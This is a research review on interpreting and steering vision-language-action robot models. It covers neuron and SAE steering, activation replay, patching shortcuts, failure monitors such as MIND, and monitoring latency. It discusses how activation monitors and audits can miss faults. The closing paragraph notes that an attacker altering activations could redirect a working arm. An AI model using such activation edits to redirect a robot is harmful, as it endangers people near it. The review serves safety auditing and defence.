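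The first attempt to steer VLAs by changing their internal activations used individual neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked up which words each MLP neuron makes more likely. In π0, neurons whose words shared a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained model outputs only movements. The researchers then chose groups of 10 or 20 neurons with themes such as "fast", "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a fixed value.

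In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved 27.7% further on average with the "fast" neurons active than with the "slow" ones. Neurons for "up" had a large effect in the late layers and almost none in the early ones.

The physical test used π0-FAST, a relative of π0, on a UR5 industrial arm. The team first trained it on demonstrations that varied in lift height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts over ten runs, and worked better than adding "low" to the instruction. Activating "high" neurons made little difference. For speed, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands while the team calculated what the steered model would have done. Activating "slow" neurons reduced the calculated speed, but activating "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unsteered model's. Lowering the lift was therefore the only change shown to work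 on a moving arm. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

In studies from 2026, several of which Grant and colleagues describe, researchers changed less basic behaviour. Swann and colleagues used SAE features to change which object π0.5 picked up when it had no instruction. Miao and colleagues raised the success rates of three VLAs by shifting one layer's activations towards those typical of successful rollouts. Jin and colleagues lowered robots' success rates by suppressing features linked to particular events in a task.

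Buurmeijer and colleagues combine reading and steering. They average the activations at one layer over all tokens, and train a linear probe with weights $W$ to produce an estimate $\hat{\xi}$ of a quantity such as the hand's height or speed. If the estimate exceeds a limit $\xi_{\max}$, they add the smallest change that brings it back:

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat{\xi})\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert^2}$$

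Suppose $W = (3, 4)$, the probe estimates a speed of 0.8 m/s and the limit is 0.5 m/s. Then $u = -0.3 \times (3, 4)/25 = (-0.036, -0.048)$, and adding $u$ lowers the estimate by 0.3. With this method, π0.5 stayed within set limits more often, both in simulation and on a real arm, and still did its tasks. But the formula guarantees only that the probe's estimate meets the limit. If the probe is wrong about the speed, the arm can still move too fast, whereas a safety filter acts on the command.

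### Replaying one task during another

During training, a cup usually stands in the same place, so one feature can represent both the cup and its location. Steering a "cup" feature therefore can't show which of the two the model responds to. To separate them, Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated, on five vision-language-action models and a smaller model without language.

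The researchers recorded a model's activations while it successfully did task A. They then gave it a different scene, told it to do task B, and replaced its activations at every step with the recorded ones. If the recorded activations represented "pick up the cup", the model might look for a cup in the new scene, but if they represented a path, it would repeat that path.

To score the result, they compared the direction of each command $a_t$ with those from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

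$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t, a_t^{B})$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means the robot is moving more like it did in task A. The main results leave out near ties, where $\Delta_t$ is within 0.05 of zero.

| Model | Rollouts | Followed task A, near ties left out | Followed task A, near ties counted | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
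| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the figures with near ties use a different measure, the direction the hand moved, and come from fewer rollouts. Only the π0.5 result is equally strong however one counts. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, 78.6% when the researchers overwrote the action expert and 25.6% when they overwrote the vision-language part. The edit was also weaker there, because it replaced only what each MLP adds to the stream.

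Two checks support the π0.5 result. Random activations of the same size made the robot fail, but it then moved more like task A in only 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about what chance would give. An equal mix of recorded and live activations redirected 34 of 35 rollouts, while a mix with only a quarter recorded activations redirected 4.

### The arm that went to the old position

The team repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, with a π0.5 model trained on seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl but the recorded activations came from stacking blocks, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 trials. When the two tasks were swapped, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but lost its grip. Without the recorded activations, the arm never did the task it hadn't been instructed to do.

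The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the gripper went to the recorded position, closed and released there. If another block was there, the gripper picked it up, and otherwise it closed on nothing.

An audit is meant to uncover facts like this. An examiner who labelled these activations from ordinary recordings would probably have written "pick up the toy", and every recording would have fit that label because the arm always went to where the toy was. Moving the toy showed that the activations specify a place rather than the toy itself. If the kitchen arm worked from such a signal and someone had just slid the cup aside, the arm's movement would look purposeful but end in the wrong spot.

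However, the finding is narrower than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the movement is nearly complete. They report that if the random starting numbers also match those in the recording, the model outputs exactly the recorded movement. Some kind of replay was therefore likely, and the arm had little chance to respond to the new scene. Without the recorded activations, the same model reached the moved object. So the complete model uses its cameras to choose a destination, and by the last layers that destination has become a set of coordinates.

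Behavioural tests also suggest that VLAs depend too much on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which π0.5's success rates fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when objects changed position. In one of Grant and colleagues' own tasks, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one group but succeeded from 23 of 25 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring groups. Coordinates in the late layers could explain such failures, but the replay doesn't prove that they do. The team also can't yet tell whether the coordinates are fixed to the workspace or relative to other things in the scene.

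### Whether instructions shape the movement

Probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction a model had received with over 99% accuracy, but the models often made little use of this information. π0.5 still did a task in 29 of 30 rollouts after being instructed not to. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no measurable effect on where π0.5's hand ended up.

In a set of tasks where one scene allows several goals, an empty instruction did reduce π0.5's success, from 92.6% to 5.8%. In a set where the visible objects reveal more about the goal, π0.5's success fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction. An auditor who relied only on the probe would have concluded that these models use their instructions.

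The instruction seems to affect the robot's actions mainly through the backbone. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to an early backbone layer of π0.5. The robot then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. Similar edits worked in three of the other four VLAs.

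They use such experiments to give investigators a rule of thumb. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, the problem is probably in the action expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the problem is probably in the backbone. The rule is based on disruptions the researchers caused, so it may not hold when a robot fails on its own.

Wulff and Cangelosi tested finer changes of wording on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 recorded steps. Replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, such as "fruit" for "apple", had fairly little effect on the action expert's computation. Swapping directions, such as "left" for "right", or deleting the instruction had a large effect. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect, even though it made the task impossible. The influence of language was concentrated in the early layers of GR00T N1.7, but appeared in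 the earliest and some later layers of π0.5.

These results are consistent with each other, because wording can slightly alter a predicted movement without changing whether the robot succeeds. They count against trying to control a VLA by telling it what not to do.

### Tools that fail without warning

Because activation patching is slow, researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching. It estimates the effect at layer $l$ from the slope of the output measure $M$:

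$$\mathrm{effect}(l) \approx (a_l^{\text{clean}} - a_l^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_{a_l} M$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes, give estimates for every layer at once. The estimates are good if the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation, and poor if the relationship is strongly nonlinear.

Wulff and Cangelosi checked the shortcut against real patching. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.946) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.089). When the researchers reversed directions in the instruction, the shortcut predicted almost no effect at several π0.5 layers where real patching found a strong one. Both models are VLAs with similar action experts, and an investigator could not have detected the difference from the shortcut's output alone. An auditor would have to run real patching on a sample of layers before relying on the shortcut.

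SAEs can mislead in a similar way. The action expert in π0.5 processes 50 tokens at once, one for each command in the coming chunk. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on the average of these 50 activations. The SAEs reproduced over 95% of the variance in the averages, but when they put the reproductions back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With SAEs that handled each token separately, it was 81.3%.

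A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose one activation controls whether the gripper opens or closes, and its values at four successive moments are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0. An SAE can reproduce that 0 perfectly, but the gripper will then never receive a signal to open or close. The measured accuracy is correct, but it applies to the average, which has already lost the timing.

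The problem depends on the model and on how researchers use the copy. Averaging made no difference to SmolVLA and improved X-VLA's performance. In small tests on three models, the collapse also mostly disappeared when researchers kept the original activations and added only the SAE's edit. This may explain why Buurmeijer and colleagues could steer with averages. They add the same change to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens.

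Averaging may also have affected an early finding about what VLAs learn. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues found most SAE features in VLAs to be memorised, meaning that they respond to a few particular scenes, and at most one in ten to be general. Swann and colleagues' SAEs worked on averages over all the tokens of a frame. Ahmed and colleagues say they find many general features when they process each token separately and keep only feature names that hold on new rollouts.

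*Beyond Task Success* (2026) sorts features by measures such as how many rollouts each appears in, how often it switches on and how long it stays active. An auditor needs this sorting because a "hand nearby" feature that responds only to one laboratory's recordings would be useless in a kitchen.

### What a model does with earlier images

Some VLAs receive the previous camera image as well as the current one, which should help when an object goes out of view. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, tested whether such models use the previous image. They studied CronusVLA and two sizes of the Octo model on 250 pairs of recorded images.

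A probe could recover some of the previous scene from the activations. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so the probe might have been reading the present. The researchers therefore predicted the previous scene $s_{t-1}$ from the current image, subtracted that prediction $\hat{s}_{t-1|t}$, and trained the probe to recover only the rest:

$$s_{t-1} - \hat{s}_{t-1|t}$$

In the smaller Octo model, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.389 to 0.019, and it was also close to zero in the other two models. The models contained almost no information about the past that wasn't already in the present image.

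They then replaced the activations for the earlier image with those from a different rollout to see whether the movement changed. Octo relied more on the earlier image when the current one was completely black, but not when it was blurred or partly covered. From the sixth layer on, a black current image made no clear difference to how much Octo relied on the earlier one. CronusVLA used the earlier image routinely, and relied on it less when the current one was black.

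If a hand moved behind a kettle, most of the image would still be clear, and a model like Octo would probably act as though the hand were gone. The models are small, with 27 million to about 500 million weights, and the researchers did not carry out the predicted movements. The probe also looked for the appearance of the earlier scene, so it could have missed more abstract information, such as how far the task had progressed.

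### Detecting a failure as it happens

Activations can show that a rollout is going wrong. Grant and colleagues predicted success from GR00T N1.5's activations with 96.4% accuracy. But an operator can't tell from such a prediction alone what is going wrong.

MIND, the system built by Ahmed and colleagues, is designed to both raise an alarm and give a reason. The researchers train an SAE on one middle layer and name its features from a list fixed in advance. The list includes facts about the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and decisions, such as "gripper closing next". They give a feature a name only if the name is accurate almost every time the feature is active, then check whether it still holds on new rollouts.

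To test a feature's effect on decisions, researchers also hold it at a high value and watch the robot. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of motion. The share of steps in which the arm moved as the feature's name predicts rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

While the robot works, MIND records whether each named feature is active, how much of the time it has been active recently, and how often it switches on and off. It combines these numbers $z_j$ into a score and sounds an alarm if the score stays high for several frames in a row. Since the score is a weighted sum, its difference from the average score $\bar{s}$ divides exactly into contributions:

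$$s - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_j - \bar{z}_j)$$

If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the model misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND reports that the model decided to close too early.

On π0.5, the named features separated failing from successful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.991, which means that a random failing case scores higher than a random successful one 99.1% of the time. A detector that used all the activations scored 0.988 and gave twice as many false alarms. Having fewer false alarms matters because they greatly outnumber real ones when faults are rare. MIND also ran on a physical robot.

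But the exact sum explains the alarm, which isn't part of the model that moves the arm. A feature can contribute heavily to the score because it often accompanies failures, even if it didn't cause this one. A language model also turns the contributions into a written explanation, which can introduce more errors.

"Failure" here means the robot never completed the task. An arm that delivered the cup but struck someone's wrist on the way would count as a success. MIND also learns its weights from recorded failures, so it might miss a kind of failure that the recordings don't contain.

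### How much time there is

When a VLA outputs commands in chunks, a monitor can read its activations less often than the control rate suggests. Grant and colleagues recorded their arm's training data at 15 steps a second, and π0.5 produces 50 commands per run. If a robot carried out all 50 at that rate, the model would run once every 3.3 seconds. A hand that appeared half a second into the chunk couldn't affect any activation for another 2.8 seconds, so even a perfect probe would miss it until then. With the 8-command chunks of OpenVLA-OFT, the longest gap would be about half a second. Developers can also rerun a model before its chunk is finished, but each run then has to be quicker. Either way, a distance sensor and a safety filter have to cover the gap between runs.

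The methods differ greatly in how much time they add to each run. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured an increase of about 1% for their probe and steering together. The other rows of this table are estimates for a hypothetical model that takes 100 milliseconds per run, assuming a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

| Method | Extra work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with steering | One small multiplication | About 1 ms |
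| Attribution patching, all layers | One more run and a backward pass | About 300 ms |
| Activation patching, one position in each of 32 layers | 33 more runs | About 3.3 s |

Faster chips would shorten all of these times. Patching also needs a second scene for comparison, such as the same counter without the hand, which a robot doesn't have while it is moving. An accident investigator can stage one or edit the original.

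Waiting for confirmation also delays an alarm. In one of MIND's examples, the score has to stay high for three frames before the alarm sounds. At 15 frames a second, that takes 0.2 seconds, and an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm in that time. The delay may be acceptable when a bowl is about to fall, but it is too long when a person's hand is 10 cm away.

### No complete account of a decision yet

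None of these studies follows a movement from the image and instruction, through the backbone and action expert, to the motors. Häon's team edited neurons in the backbone, Wulff and Cangelosi examined the action expert on recorded data, and MIND reads selected layers. The replay experiment came closest to isolating what one part contributes, but it overwrote everything in that part at once. It showed that the late activations specify a place, but it didn't show how the model worked out which place.

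None of these studies has cleared a robot for use. They don't plant a fault, such as a reaction to red sleeves, and ask outsiders to find it, so they give no success rates for VLAs comparable to those from AuditBench. Häon's and Grant's teams used toys and blocks in their physical tests, which don't show how an arm would behave near a person. Grant and colleagues recommend that anyone about to deploy a VLA test its behaviour by changing the scene, including the positions of objects, and seeing whether the robot still succeeds.

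They also point out that an attacker who could change the model's activations could use their technique to redirect a working arm without retraining the model. A manufacturer could therefore let a monitor read a robot's activations while it works, and run the experiments that change them on a copy of the model that isn't connected to any motors.
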